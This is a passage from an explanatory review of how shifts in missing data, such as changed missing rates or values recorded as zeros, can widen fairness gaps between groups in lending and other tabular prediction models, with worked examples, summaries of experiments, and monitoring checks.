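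Updating the fill value separately for each group would widen the true positive rate gap here from 10 to 15 points. The observed averages are 0.53 in group A and 0.47 in group B, so the lender would approve group A's applicants with missing values and refuse group B's. Jeanselme and colleagues proved that filling missing values with a group's own average can increase the imputation error for a disadvantaged group and widen the difference between groups. Jeong and colleagues' earlier suggestion to impute separately for each group came from an analysis in which values went missing completely at random within each group.

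Arif Khan and colleagues give a possible example from hiring. Older women may withhold their salaries because they expect discrimination. An employer that treats the missing values as completely random could underestimate these women's salaries and reinforce the existing pay gap.

### When the model does not receive group membership

Developers often leave group membership out of a model's inputs. If missingness depends on the group, a shift can then change what a missing value predicts.

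Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the missing rates change as in the credit bureau example. When 10% of each group lack a record, half of all applicants without one would repay. After the switch, they all belong to group B, so only 40% would repay. In general, the probability is

P(repays | missing) = (n_A r_A p_A + n_B r_B p_B) / (n_A r_A + n_B r_B)

where n is a group's size, r its missing rate and p its repayment rate. Doubling both missing rates would leave the probability at 50%, because the groups would still account for the same shares of the missing records.

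Missingness within each group is completely random before and after the switch, but Jeong and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that this does not make it completely random in the whole population. Zhou and colleagues show that missingness shift reduces to covariate shift when missingness depends only on inputs that are never missing. Here it depends on group membership, which is not an input.

Including group membership keeps the predictions correct, at 60% for a missing record in group A and 40% in group B. With the cutoff still above 50%, the two models give these results:

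| | Group excluded, before | Group excluded, after | Group included, before | Group included, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A / B | 90% / 90% | 100% / 80% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 80% |
| Selection rate, A / B | 54% / 36% | 60% / 32% | 64% / 36% | 60% / 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Without group membership, the gap in true positive rates grows from zero to 20 points while accuracy rises slightly. With group membership, the gap doubles from 10 to 20 points, while accuracy and the 28-point difference in selection rates stay the same.

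Correcting the prediction can create a true positive rate gap. If the lender leaves group membership out of the model and approves anyone with at least a 45% chance of repaying, the old model approves applicants without a record. After the switch, it still approves everyone who would repay, but also 20% of group B's future defaulters. A model refitted to the new data would refuse applicants without a record, because only 40% of them repay. Accuracy would rise from 94% to 96%, but the true positive rate gap would grow from zero to 20 points.

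### When the table records gaps as zeros

*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies how hidden gaps, like those in the vaccination records, affect fairness. American government agencies often have records of medical care paid for by public insurance programmes such as Medicaid, but not by private insurers. A privately insured person's mental health visits may therefore appear as zero.

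Their theory covers linear models that select the people with the highest predictions. The true inputs follow the same normal distribution in both groups, but some values in one column are replaced with 0, at a rate that can differ between groups. If the replacement rates are equal, the model selects both groups at the same rate. If they differ, which group is selected more often depends on the cutoff and on how widely the predictions vary.

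Losing information usually brings a group's predictions closer to the average, so fewer people exceed a high cutoff and more exceed a low one. But the predictions can spread out if the effects of two columns normally cancel. In Zhou and colleagues' earlier example, with b = 3, c = 1 and a = −3, the complete-data model's predictions have a variance of 1 when X₁ is visible and 10 when it is recorded as 0. About 2% of people with a visible X₁ would exceed a cutoff of 2, compared with 26% of people whose X₁ is missing.

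Akpinar and colleagues consider this second case uncommon. They took census data, constructed outcomes that were linear in the inputs, and replaced some of one group's values with zeros. When those values were education or hours worked, the model selected fewer people from the affected group, whether that group was men or women. The same happened with the number of prior convictions in COMPAS.

They also used data from an American county to predict which newborns child protective services would remove from their families within three years. When they set the behavioural health columns to zero for mothers not on Medicaid, the model selected families on Medicaid about 10% more often at overall selection rates of up to 10%. They refitted the model after changing the data, so the result combines the effects of missing values on training and on prediction.

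In the COMPAS experiment, training only on rows with at least one prior conviction recovered the correct coefficients but increased the disparity. Unlike that model, the model fitted to all the rows had learned to rely more on correlated columns when the number of convictions was often wrong.

### When fairness survives or improves

In the credit bureau example, if the missing rate rises from 10% to 20% in both groups, both true positive rates fall to 80% and no gap opens. But equal increases can still widen a gap if the lender's method for handling incomplete rows works better for one group. Suppose the lender checks bank histories when credit records are missing, and this check identifies 80% of group A's future repayers but only 40% of group B's. Raising the missing rate from 10% to 50% in both groups would then widen the true positive rate gap from 4 to 20 points.

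A shift also has little effect if the model hardly uses the affected column, since the selection rate is then similar with and without the value. A developer could therefore remove a column, but removal can create its own disparity. When Akpinar and colleagues removed hours worked from their income model, it selected more women and fewer men than the model with complete data did. Women in the dataset worked an average of 35 hours a week and men 40.

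A shift can also reduce an existing gap. In the earlier example, where the job field was missing for 10% of group A and 30% of group B, the stricter lender's true positive rates were 72% and 56%. If a better form reduced group B's missing rate to 10%, both rates would be 72%. If group A's missing rate instead rose to 30%, the gap would close only because group A's true positive rate would fall to 56%.

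*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) supports collecting better data about disadvantaged groups. It finds that classifiers working with uncertain information tend to miss more of the qualified people in groups with lower average outcomes, even when the inputs include no sensitive data. To equalise true positive rates, a developer must either select disproportionately many people from such a group or classify its members more accurately. A shift that makes the group's records more complete can help improve that accuracy.

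### How the metrics respond

The effect on each metric depends partly on what the lender does when a value is missing. In the original credit bureau example, where half of each group would repay, a lender that approved applicants without a record would have the same overall accuracy but make different errors.

| Metric | Refuses missing, before (both groups) | Refuses missing, after (A / B) | Approves missing, before (both groups) | Approves missing, after (A / B) |
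|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% | 50% / 40% | 55% | 50% / 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 100% / 80% | 100% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% / 0% | 10% | 0% / 20% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 100% / 90% | 95% | 100% / 90% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 100% | 100% / 100% | 91% | 100% / 83% |

Equal opportunity fails only for the lender that refuses applicants with missing records, while equalized odds fails for both lenders. Demographic parity also fails for both, but in opposite directions. Both lenders violate what *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) calls overall accuracy equality, which requires the model to be equally accurate for each group.

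Some other shifts affect fewer metrics. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. A fixed model's true and false positive rates do not change within either group, so an equalized odds guarantee still holds, but selection rates can change.

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) studies the opposite case, in which using a model changes decisions and therefore outcomes, but not the distribution of the model's inputs. Selection rates then stay the same, while true and false positive rates can change. A missingness shift changes the recorded inputs even among people with the same outcome and group, so it can affect all three rates.

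A model can stay calibrated within groups even when a missingness shift opens a gap in true positive rates. A model is calibrated within groups if, for example, half of the people in each group with a predicted 50% chance of repaying do repay. A Bayes predictor that receives group membership remains calibrated within each group after an ignorable shift, because its predictions for each kind of row are still correct. In the credit bureau example, the predictions are calibrated for both groups before and after the switch, yet the lender that refuses applicants without records ends up with a 20-point gap in true positive rates.

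## How much does fairness change in experiments?

The examples so far show that a missingness shift can open a gap between groups, but not how large such gaps are in models trained on real tables. The largest experiment on this question used Shades-of-Null, a test suite Arif Khan and colleagues built to compare ways of handling missing values. They ran 29,736 pipelines, each combining a table, a way of deleting values, a way of handling the missing values, a predictive model and a random seed.

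### How the experiment works

Arif Khan and colleagues deleted values from seven complete tables, so they controlled the missingness mechanism in both the training and test data. They compared 15 ways of handling the missing values, including deletion, median fills, missForest and several neural networks, two of which specialise in MNAR data. They combined these with six types of predictive model: decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network.

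Each table has its own social scenario for who withholds what. The smallest table comes from an Indian health questionnaire, and the task is to predict who has diabetes. Values go missing in four columns: family history of diabetes, regular medicine, physical activity and hours of sleep. In the MCAR version, everyone is equally likely to leave these blank. In the MAR version, women leave family history and medicine blank more often than men, and people aged 40 or over leave physical activity and sleep blank more often than younger people. In the MNAR version, people with a family history of diabetes are more likely to omit it, and inactive people are more likely to leave physical activity blank.

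The researchers paired each of the three missingness mechanisms in the training data with each of the three in the test data, which gave three combinations without a shift and six with one. They set the missing rate at 30% in both datasets. They then varied one rate at a time while keeping the other at 30%. The training rate was 10%, 30% or 50%, and the test rate ranged from 10% to 50%. They used the ten most effective imputers for these shift experiments.

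The missingness rates that Arif Khan and colleagues list for the MAR version are ambiguous. For family history, they give a probability of 0.2 for women and 0.1 for men. If these are rates within each sex, only about 14% of the column is missing, so switching from MCAR to MAR also roughly halves the missing rate. But the two numbers add up to the intended 30%, as do the pairs for the other columns, so they may instead be shares of all rows. In that case, family history is missing for about 53% of women and 16% of men.

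Shades-of-Null also fixes a flaw in the original missForest code, which refits itself on whatever table it fills, including the test data. In an experiment, that code could adapt to a shift before estimating any missing values. In Shades-of-Null, every imputer learns only from the training data.

### Results without a shift

The main fairness measure was the true positive rate gap, here the disadvantaged group's rate minus everyone else's. When the missingness mechanism and rate were the same in training and test data, almost every imputer roughly preserved the gap of a model trained on complete data, under all three mechanisms. The complete-data gap was about −10 points for non-white women in a task predicting incomes above $50,000, and about 20 points for the youngest and oldest customers in a bank marketing task. It was close to zero for heart disease, employment and German credit.

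BoostClean was the exception. It chooses how to fill in missing values while training its own predictive model. It moved the income gap from −10 points to about zero and halved the bank gap, but widened the gap in predicting who passes the American bar exam from −8 to −10 points.

Imputing missing values equally well for both groups did not ensure equally good predictions. On the diabetes table under MAR, four imputers reproduced the missing columns' distributions about equally well for women and men, but the resulting gaps in true positive rate between the two groups ranged from 4 to 12 percentage points.

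### MissForest under a shift

The main text of the study reports results for a random forest on the diabetes dataset. F1 was most robust to shifts in both the missing rate and the mechanism when missForest was the imputer, but missForest's effect on fairness was much less regular. The next table compares the true positive rate gap under missForest with that of the complete-data model as the missing rate in training varied and the missing rate in testing stayed at 30%.

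| Mechanism in training | 10% missing in training | 30% missing in training | 50% missing in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | wider gap | about the same | wider gap |
| MAR | about the same | wider gap | about the same |

With MCAR training data, fairness worsened when the training and test missingness rates differed, whereas with MAR training data it worsened when they matched. With MNAR training data, the fairness gap grew with the training missingness rate if the test data were MCAR or MAR, and stayed constant if the test data were also MNAR. Arif Khan and colleagues found no consistent trend across imputers, mechanisms and training rates, and concluded that fairness is highly sensitive to missingness shift.

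The gap changed less when the test rate varied. As test missingness rose, the gap stayed stable for the imputers missForest, AutoML (which searches for a suitable neural network for each column) and NOMI (which combines a neural network with information from similar rows). It generally widened for BoostClean, the neural network DataWig and one of the two imputers designed for MNAR data. With deletion, it widened when training and test data were both MCAR or both MNAR, but narrowed when both were MAR.

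Each training rate produces a new imputer and a new random forest, so the erratic gaps compare different models. Varying the test rate is closer to what happens when a lender's form changes after deployment, because the model stays the same but receives different rows. When the test rate varied, missForest preserved fairness on this table. Its erratic results are more relevant to a developer who retrains after the missing rate has changed and assumes that the old fairness test still applies.

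### Other tables and metrics

The appendix shows that the same shift can improve fairness on one table and worsen it on another. When Arif Khan and colleagues trained on MCAR data, the true positive rate gap on the diabetes table could be worse with MNAR test data than with MCAR test data, but on the bank table it was better.

Other metrics also moved in different directions. As the missingness rate in the diabetes training data rose, the gap in true negative rates improved with most imputers, while the difference and ratio of selection rates worsened. The largest departures from the complete-data model came with MAR training data at a 30% missingness rate, the same rate as in the test data, so a mismatch in rates cannot be the only cause of these departures.

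The pattern was clearer when the test rate varied. All three metrics changed most when the training data were MCAR or MAR and the test data were MNAR, and the changes grew with the test rate. The metrics changed relatively little for the other combinations, including when both training and test data were MNAR. This partly fits the theory, since an imputer trained on MCAR or MAR data has no information about a later MNAR mechanism. But a change from MNAR to MCAR is not ignorable either, and it had little effect.

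The published version also gives rank correlations across many pipelines, grouped by the missingness mechanism in training. The choice of imputer was almost unrelated to the true positive rate gap, with correlations between about −0.02 and 0.03. The type of predictive model mattered more. One of the neural networks tended to have smaller gaps (correlations of 0.19 to 0.20), and gradient-boosted trees tended to have larger ones (−0.10 to −0.11). A model's F1 was only very weakly correlated with the gap (0.04 to 0.06). These figures pool different tables, so opposite effects may cancel.

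In Shades-of-Null, Arif Khan and colleagues call deletion the least effective strategy for accuracy, fairness and stability, but the fairness results weaken this recommendation. Deletion was associated with very slightly smaller true positive rate gaps in the study's correlations, and it improved fairness on the bank table under MAR and MNAR. Bhatti and colleagues also found it the fairest method on average. The case against deletion rests mainly on accuracy and stability. On the diabetes table, for example, it reduced F1 by as much as 0.1.

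### Could chance explain the changes?

The diabetes table has only 905 usable rows, of which 633 were used for training. That leaves 272 test rows, with about 33 women and 46 men who have diabetes. One more missed diagnosis among the women lowers their true positive rate by about 3 percentage points.

The next table gives rough estimates of the sampling error for all seven datasets, calculated from the published group sizes. They are not results from the study, and they assume a true positive rate of 80% in both groups and a single test set.

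| Task | Test rows | Positive cases, disadvantaged group | Positive cases, everyone else | 95% margin on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 272 | 33 | 46 | ±18 |
| German credit | 300 | 17 | 193 | ±20 |
| Income | 3,000 | 119 | 930 | ±8 |
| Bar exam | 4,160 | 246 | 3,456 | ±5 |
| Bank marketing | 8,001 | 123 | 810 | ±8 |
| Heart disease | 14,000 | 4,523 | 2,475 | ±2 |
| Employment | 60,528 | 6,353 | 28,149 | ±1 |

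The researchers used six random seeds, each with its own split into training and test rows. Averaging over the six splits would narrow the diabetes margin to about 12 points. Six independent samples would narrow it to 7, but these splits reuse the same people.

Comparisons between missingness conditions are more precise than this because they can use the same test rows, but chance still affects them. If a change in missingness flips the predictions for a random 10% of the people with diabetes, the 95% range for the resulting change in the gap is about ±14 points in one split and ±6 points averaged over six splits. The differences between conditions in the diabetes results are at most about 15 points, since the graph's axis runs from 5 to 20 points.

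The 10% figure is realistic. To measure stability, Arif Khan and colleagues trained each model 50 times on random samples of the same training data. On the diabetes table, their stability score was about 0.9, which implies that two of these models would give different predictions for roughly 5% to 10% of people. Some of the change in the gap would therefore occur even if a developer retrained the model without any shift, and the lack of a consistent trend is what we would expect from chance.

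Table size may also explain part of the study's main contrast, between fairness that is "mostly preserved" without a shift and "highly sensitive" under one. The graphs of fairness without a shift cover five tables with at least 15,000 rows, while the main text's graphs of fairness under a shift cover only the smaller diabetes table. The heart disease and employment tables are large enough to detect changes of a few points, but the appendix's graphs of the true positive rate gap under a shift in mechanism omit them and cover diabetes, the bar exam and bank marketing.

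Arif Khan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated gaps are a limitation. They argue that the losses they observed probably understate the true ones, because the original tables already contain unknown errors and the added gaps degrade the data further. That is plausible for accuracy but not for fairness, which can improve or worsen.

### Testing a model with a fairness constraint

Shades-of-Null includes no fairness interventions, so it does not show whether a fairness limit enforced in training still holds after a shift. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021) had already tested this in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* by predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from the records of 24,852 stays in an American critical care unit.

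They combined a fairness constraint with a way of choosing columns that should behave the same in the source and the target. A developer first draws a causal graph that includes an extra variable C, which stands for the dataset, with arrows from C to everything that may change. With Y for the outcome and A for the sensitive attribute, a program then looks for a set of columns S that meets two conditions:

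P_s(Y | S) = P_t(Y | S)

P_s(S | Y, A) = P_t(S | Y, A)

Under the first condition, the shift is at most a covariate shift for the chosen columns. Under the second, people with the same group and outcome have the same distribution of these columns in source and target. Each group's true and false positive rates under a fixed model are then the same in source and target, so an equalized odds limit that holds in the source also holds in the target. The program ranks sets of columns by their prediction error in the source, picks the set with the lowest error that meets both conditions according to the graph, and trains a model on it under the fairness constraint. If no set qualifies, it returns no model. The method depends on a correct graph, because source data alone cannot confirm the conditions.

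In a simulated flu diagnosis task, choosing columns in this way kept accuracy stable under a large shift but led to larger fairness violations. Adding the constraint kept the violations small with little loss of accuracy.

For the kidney experiment, Singh and colleagues put two thirds of the stays in the source and one third in the target. They removed half of the women from the source, which reduced women's share from 40% to 25%. They also deleted the blood urea nitrogen test result, a strong predictor of kidney injury, for a random half of the target patients and filled the gaps with the mean. The column selection method left this test out of the model. The next table gives median results over 50 runs with gradient-boosted trees.

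| Model | Equalized odds violation | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| All columns | 0.0404 | 0.626 |
| Selected columns | 0.0370 | 0.651 |
| All columns, fairness constraint | 0.0193 | 0.620 |
| Selected columns, fairness constraint | 0.0193 | 0.645 |

The constraint roughly halved the violation, whether or not the model used the blood test. Column selection improved the predictions, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Dropping the test worked better than keeping it with half its values replaced by the mean.

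The violations are small partly because Singh and colleagues define a violation as the largest difference between a group's rate and the rate for all patients, rather than the difference between the two groups. Women make up 40% of the target, so a violation of 0.0404 corresponds to a gap between women and men of about 7 percentage points, and 0.0193 to a gap of about 3.

The comparison has no unshifted baseline, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.0404 came from the shift. Singh and colleagues also changed the share of women and the missing rate together, and they note that the results mix the effect of mean imputation with that of their own method. This is a mild test because values were equally likely to be missing for women and men. Large disparities can arise when one group loses more information than the other, as in the credit bureau example.

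Singh and colleagues also proved that, among fair models, theirs has the lowest worst-case error across all targets that meet the two conditions. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal true positive rates or equal true negative rates, but not equalized odds, which was the constraint in the kidney experiment.

### Choosing a method on the wrong kind of gaps

Developers usually compare several methods on validation data and deploy the best one. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the pattern of missing values in the validation data differs from the pattern in deployment. The study used time series, which are sequences of measurements such as sensor readings, and did not measure fairness.

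The researchers trained three classifiers on complete data from each of 64 datasets. They then deleted 5% to 30% of the values in the validation and test data, either at scattered points or in one continuous block, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. At each rate, both patterns removed the same number of values.

Choosing the classifier using data with the wrong pattern of missing values reduced its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, by 1.14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.51). The loss was negligible with 5% of values missing and reached 2.46 points with 30%. It averaged 1.84 points when the test data had scattered gaps and 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, when the test data had blocks of missing values.

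The mismatch changed the choice of classifier in 35.5% of comparisons. The new choice was worse in 58% of these cases and better in 37%. Even with matching patterns, the chosen classifier was on average at least 2 points worse than the best available one, because validation sets were often small. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving the validation data the pattern expected in deployment. Developers of tabular models could do the same when comparing imputers, but these results don't show how much it would help fairness.

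### Naturally occurring shifts

No published study appears to measure a model's fairness before and after a documented, natural missingness shift. Arif Khan and colleagues knew of no dataset suitable for such a test and propose creating one as future work. Zhou and colleagues used records from two real hospitals but measured predictive performance, not fairness.

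## Can a deployer detect the shift and its effect on fairness?

The organisation that uses a model, its deployer, can count the missing values in new rows as soon as they arrive. If it knows which group each person belongs to, it can also compare missing rates and selection rates between groups. Comparing true positive rates also requires outcomes, which may arrive late or never. A lender, for example, learns who repays only months or years after its decision, and it usually never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

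### What the early figures reveal

In the earlier credit bureau example, the overall missing rate and accuracy stayed the same while the gap in true positive rates grew from zero to 20 points. Counting missing values separately for each group would have revealed the change at once, because group A's missing rate fell from 10% to zero and group B's rose to 20%. The selection rates also changed, from 45% in both groups to 50% in group A and 40% in group B.

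Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, say that deployed models rarely decline uniformly across subgroups. Some teams already monitor subgroups. In four of the seven sessions with practitioners in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), participants described tracking figures separately for customer segments, such as countries. But routine monitoring often leaves out fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that none of the seven monitoring tests in a 2017 checklist for production systems covers fairness. It adds that AIF360 and Fairlearn, two open-source fairness toolkits, assess a model only at a single point in time.

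A deployer who tracks missing rates by column and group will still overlook some harmful shifts. In an earlier example, income and bank balance were each missing for 10% of both groups before and after the shift, but in group B they began to be missing from the same rows. The deployer would notice this change only by counting the rows that lack both.

In another example, 10% of each group lacked a credit record both before and after the shift, but after it the missing records were mostly those of future repayers in group B and future defaulters in group A. A deployer could not detect this change by counting missing values. The selection rate would move from 45% in both groups to 47.5% in group A and 42.5% in group B. That difference would be twice its standard error only if each group had at least about 800 applicants.

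### Why small groups are hardest to monitor

If a share p of n people lack a value, the standard error of the measured missing rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When the true missing rate is 10%, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 2 percentage points for a group of 200 people and 5.5 points for a group of 30. Suppose a lender receives 30 applications a month from a small group and raises an alarm if seven or more lack a credit record. If the true missing rate stays at 10%, about 3% of months will produce a false alarm. If the rate doubles to 20%, the alarm will go off in about 39% of months. With 200 applications a month and a similar false alarm rate, the lender would detect the doubling in more than 95% of months.

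True positive rates are even harder to measure, because they exclude everyone with a negative outcome. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN* that the relevant sample size is the number of positive cases in the smaller group. If 15 of the 30 applicants would repay and the true positive rate is 90%, its standard error is about 8 percentage points.

A group can be too small for any result to count as evidence. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a model refuses 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before the disparity is statistically significant. At the overall refusal rate, 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time.

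A finding of "no significant gap" can therefore mean that the groups are treated equally or that there is too little data to tell. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score with this ambiguity. The score counts only the part of a gap that exceeds the margin of error, so a measured gap of 10 points with a margin of 12 scores zero, as does a measured gap of zero. A deployer that uses such a score also needs to report the margin.

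Pooling several months of data reduces the error but delays the alarm. The lender with 30 applications a month would need almost seven months to collect 200. Alternatively, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitor adds up the amount by which each month's gap exceeds an allowance and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Several small excesses can therefore add up to an alarm.

The alarm threshold is hard to set. Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. Its false alarms and missed shifts depended much more on which random set of patients it monitored than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set did not work reliably on another. Monitoring many figures also produces false alarms. A lender that tests 20 columns in each of five groups every month, each at the 5% level, should expect about five false alarms a month even if nothing changes.

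### Waiting for outcomes

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed COMPAS risk scores from 2013 and 2014 in the order defendants received them. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so nobody could confirm a false positive until two years had passed. Once outcomes started to arrive, the monitor established unfairness in less than a month. A missingness shift could therefore affect two years of decisions before this kind of monitor had any data on it.

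A lender cannot measure the true positive rate gap just by waiting for repayment outcomes, because it sees them only for applicants it approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap among approved applicants is always zero. Since everyone in that sample was approved, the measured true positive rate is 100% in every group, however many creditworthy people the lender refused.

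Valdrighi and colleagues instead predict the outcomes of refused applicants and combine them with the known ones. For each group, the measured true positive rate is then

true rate × (1 − rε / φ)

Here r is the share of the group that the lender refuses, ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among those refused, and φ is the share of the whole group counted as repayers.

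In the credit bureau example, the lender refuses 60% of group B after the switch, and one in six of those refused would have repaid. If the predictor correctly gives applicants without a record a 50% chance of repayment, the formula returns the true rate of 80%. If it treats them all as defaulters, ε is −1/6 and φ is 40%, so the measured rate is 100% and the measured gap disappears. The predictor depends on the same missing records as the lending model, so a missingness shift can distort both the lending decisions and the measurement of their fairness.

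A more direct solution is to approve some applicants at random and observe whether they repay. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) mentions this option but warns of its financial and social effects. If half of a group would repay and the model's true positive rate for that group is 80%, measuring that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 128 random approvals in the group, and about 64 of those borrowers would default.

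### Did people change, or only the records?

A deployer cannot tell from a drop in recorded values alone what caused it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users to their listening history and enters zeros, in which case their behaviour and risk of leaving have not changed.

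Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried three ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new outcomes. The simplest assumes that the score has not changed. Importance weighting gives more weight to old rows that resemble the new ones, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport pairs new rows with old ones and uses the old rows' outcomes, which suits a change in recording. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

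| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity recorded as zero for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only for the cause it assumes. When both changes happened together, each method did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

Their own method, counterfactual model testing, reproduces each change separately on old rows with known outcomes. Suppose a failure has left age missing in 60% of new rows. The deployer deletes age from old rows until the same share is missing, and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then weights the old rows so that the columns unaffected by the failure, such as country, have the same distribution as in the new data. It runs the model on these rows and compares the predictions with the known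 outcomes. Repeating the test without the deletions estimates how much a repair would help.

This requires the deployer to know what broke. Leest and colleagues recommend keeping records of how the software produced each value, including whether it found a matching customer profile and when it last updated the data.

The evaluation used 12 public datasets and three further prediction tasks. The differences between the old and new populations were real, and the faults were simulated. When the fault was missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy on the 12 datasets was 3.38 percentage points with no change assumed, 2.54 with only the population change reproduced, 2.69 with only the fault reproduced, and 1.70 with both reproduced. For loan defaults, reproducing both reduced the error from 6.71 to 1.46 points. However, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1 on the loan data.

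A longer simulation of the music service showed that the size of a fault did not reliably indicate how much it harmed performance. In one week, the system failed to find profiles for a substantial share of users, but fixing this would have barely improved F1. A change in how payment types were recorded had a larger effect. The method also missed a sharp decline in performance in a week when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled.

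These experiments measured performance, not fairness, and assumed that the deployer had correctly identified the faults. The main tests also deleted values at random across all rows. A fairness test needs faults that affect some kinds of rows more than others, and Leest and colleagues leave further study of such faults to future work.

In the credit bureau example, the lender would run such a test on past applicants with known outcomes, including some it approved at random. It would delete one in nine of group B's remaining records, which raises the missing rate from 10% to 20%. The old model's true positive rate for group B would then be 80%. The lender cannot restore group A's missing records, but if they were missing at random, it could estimate the new rate of 100% from the group A applicants who have records. The lender could then predict the 20-point gap before any new loan was due.

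The test would fail in the example where the missing rates stay at 10% but future repayers in group B lose their records more often. It would have no change in the rates to reproduce, so it would predict equal true positive rates when the real gap is 10 points.

### When the gaps are disguised

A count of blank cells leaves out missing values that have been replaced with real-looking entries. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch et al., 2026) lists common placeholders such as −1, 999 and 000-000-0000. These often appear because a field is compulsory and the true value is unavailable, or because people give a false answer to protect their privacy. In one example, the database records 12 345 678 901 as the tax number of a new employee who has not supplied one.

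A lender that makes its income question compulsory might see the missing rate fall to zero while applicants enter guesses, so its monitoring figures would improve even though the data had got worse. A sudden rise in one repeated value would reveal some of these guesses, but Bhadauria and colleagues warn that detection can be impossible when disguised missing values are rare and resemble the rest of the column.

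Missing values recorded as zeros are especially hard to detect because zeros are often genuine. In the earlier vaccination example, a comparison with federal figures revealed the discrepancy. If the true values have not changed and zeros replace them at random, a deployer can use the share of non-zero entries to estimate how the missing rate has changed relative to the training data. Zhou and colleagues use this to adapt models.

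### When group membership is missing

Any comparison between groups depends on knowing who belongs to which group. Suppose half of group B decline to state their group, and 30% of those who decline lack a credit record, compared with 10% of those who state it. The group's true missing rate is 20%, but the lender measures 10%.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested whether missing group labels change an audit's recommendation. The audits used American census survey data to choose among five ways of training or adjusting a model. Hiding between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with no labels hidden and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%.

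This does not mean that missing labels are harmless. The reruns also used different samples of people, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. More importantly, Tomar hid the labels only from the methods being compared and kept them for measuring fairness. A real auditor without those labels would also be less certain of the fairness gap.

Tomar proposes that every audit disclose nine items, including the number of people whose group is unknown, whether some groups are more likely to lack labels, and how much the results change in an ordinary rerun. Audits should also report how well the model works for the worst-off group. One method, which sets separate cutoffs to equalise error rates, reduced the equalized odds gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but it also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off group.

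New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these audits can leave people out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that auditors may not use inferred race or sex, so people who do not report them are excluded from the comparison. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. That percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure, since in an audit of 100,000 applicants it could exclude a group of 1,900.

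Inferring group membership can bias estimates of disparity. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that a standard estimate based on predicted race is biased if decisions still correlate with race after accounting for the other recorded information. The method is therefore unreliable when the model may be discriminating.

People can also volunteer the information. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for employers in the European Union, where the law requires monitoring of high-risk hiring systems but restricts the use of sensitive data. After receiving their result, candidates can give their details to an independent third party. The third party adds a random number to each coded answer, sends the sum to the employer, keeps what is needed to reverse the addition, and deletes the original. The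 two organisations can then jointly calculate group figures without either seeing an individual's answer. Candidates who decline get a dummy code, so the employer cannot tell who took part.

A large European job platform ran the calculations on 1,778,532 applications in about 46 minutes, which shows that they are practical at scale. However, the platform simulated the third party and used only age and gender data that it already had. The trial did not test how many candidates would donate or how donors would differ from other candidates. The applications were for 8,429 jobs, an average of about 211 per job. If one candidate in ten donated, the average job would have about 21 donors across all the groups.

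If willingness to donate depends on group membership, He and colleagues suggest reporting a range that covers every possible way to assign people of unknown group. Suppose 100 applicants say they belong to group B, and the employer selects 40 of them. Another 50 do not state their group, and the employer selects 20 of them. Group B's selection rate could be as low as 31%, if it includes all 30 rejected applicants of unknown group and none of the 20 selected, or as high as 50%, if it includes all 20 selected and none of the 30 rejected. This range does not account for sampling error.

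### Checks worth making

| Check | Failure it catches | Needs new outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rate of each column within each group | One group loses data while the overall rate stays the same | No |
| Share of each group's rows that lack important columns together | Gaps start to coincide in the same people | No |
| Selection rate of each group | Different people have missing values, although the missing rates are unchanged | No |
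| Frequency of zeros, defaults and repeated values, by group | A new form replaces blanks with false entries | No |
| Comparison with outside figures or a hand-checked sample | Disguised values blend in with real ones | No |
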